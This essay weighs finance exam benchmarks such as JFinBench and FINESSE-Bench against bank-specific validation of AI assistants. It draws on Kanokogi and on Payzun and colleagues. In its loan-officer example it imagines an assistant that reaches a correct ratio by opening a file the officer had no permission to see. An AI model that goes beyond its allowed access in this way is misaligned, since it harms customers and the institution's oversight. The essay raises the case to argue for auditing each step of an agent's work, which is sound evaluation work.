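This comparison probably understates the relationship. Apart from Claude's, the work scores fall within six points of each other, so chance affects their order. Knowing Japanese tax law also does little to help a model read US company filings, and Finance Agent lets models look things up. Models as weak as GPT-3.5 would most likely do badly on both tests, so including several of them would raise the correlation. Among recent models, though, an exam score from one country is a poor way to choose an assistant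 for research in another.

### What an exam leaves out

An exam question arrives with the relevant facts and has one best answer. The candidate doesn't have to decide which of 1,300 emails matter.

In *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, a post on CFA Institute's blog, Kanokogi (2026) writes that passing all three levels of the CFA exam gave him a foundation but did not make him a good analyst. He developed judgement later, through painful mistakes in the market and work with good investors. The institute surveys practitioners to decide what the curriculum should cover, so the exams test the part of the job that people have written down. Kanokogi thinks AI has now mastered that part, but he argues that AI agents still miss inconsistent assumptions, industry-specific signals, and claims by company managers that an experienced analyst would question.

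In a 2025 blog post, CFA Institute likewise argued that analysts need insights beyond the consensus views that are enough to pass an exam. The institute benefits if human analysts remain valuable, but its own rules support the argument by requiring more than exams for the charter. According to Entrepreneur, candidates need two references and practical skills training as well as the work experience.

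### Why exam scores are still useful

Exams are still an easy way to find gaps in knowledge. In JFinBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on three of the six exams but only 79.4% on the one for tax accountants, which consists of essays and long calculations. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48.1% on the same exam. Sugiura and colleagues note that Kimi reportedly beats GPT-6 Astra on a coding test, so coding results alone would not have predicted that it would trail Astra by 26 points on Japanese tax.

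This knowledge still matters when models can search the web. Their ranking on the Japanese exams was much the same with and without search (rank correlation 0.87). A model that has learned the relevant rule is more likely to recognize that it applies, and a model that hasn't learned that a rule exists may never search for it.

Exams can also separate models that older tests no longer can. In *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 80% to 94% on three established public benchmarks for finance and 65% to 86% on five exam-style sets. The lower scores leave more room for differences between models, but they don't alone prove that those differences matter at work. Faulty questions could also lower the scores.

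A low exam score is often more informative than a high one. A model that can't work out how a bond's price responds to interest rates will probably make bad mistakes in bond research, even with good tools. Answering such questions correctly doesn't rule out other mistakes, such as using the wrong year's accounts.

### From a score to a decision to deploy

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that financial institutions should not approve a system for use based on benchmark performance alone. They call benchmarks "sampling instruments", which measure performance on known types of task but do not establish whether a particular system is safe in a particular institution.

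Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its loan officers. The assistant finds a customer's documents, calculates some ratios, drafts a recommendation and decides whether to refer the case to a person. A benchmark may test the calculation, but it can't test the search through the bank's own files or the rule for referring difficult cases. A test that grades only the final answer would also pass an assistant that produced a correct ratio after opening a file the loan officer had no permission to see.

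Payzun and colleagues want institutions to examine five areas: the data, the design of the system, its performance, how people use and govern it, and the technical implementation. For an agent, the examination includes a record of each search and calculation as well as the final answer. They also want reports to include the worst failures, because an average can hide a rare but very expensive mistake.

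Testing has to continue because models are updated. Tests published in 2026 list Claude Fable 5 in July, Fable 5.1 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. A new version may score higher on a benchmark but be worse at citing sources or referring doubtful cases. Payzun and colleagues recommend that a bank repeat its own tests, including cases the system previously failed, each time the model changes.

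Their paper is an argument from experience and doesn't measure how often systems with good benchmark scores fail in use. They work at Prometeia, which has validated AI applications in financial institutions, so they may have a commercial interest in more validation. Their central point doesn't depend on failure rates or their motives, because a benchmark that contains none of a bank's documents can't show that a system retrieves the right ones.

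Benchmark scores are still a sensible way to decide which models to try first. The number of cases the bank then needs in its own test depends on how much risk it is willing to accept. For good evidence that fewer than 1% of recommendations contain a serious error, the bank needs to test about 300 representative cases and find no serious errors.
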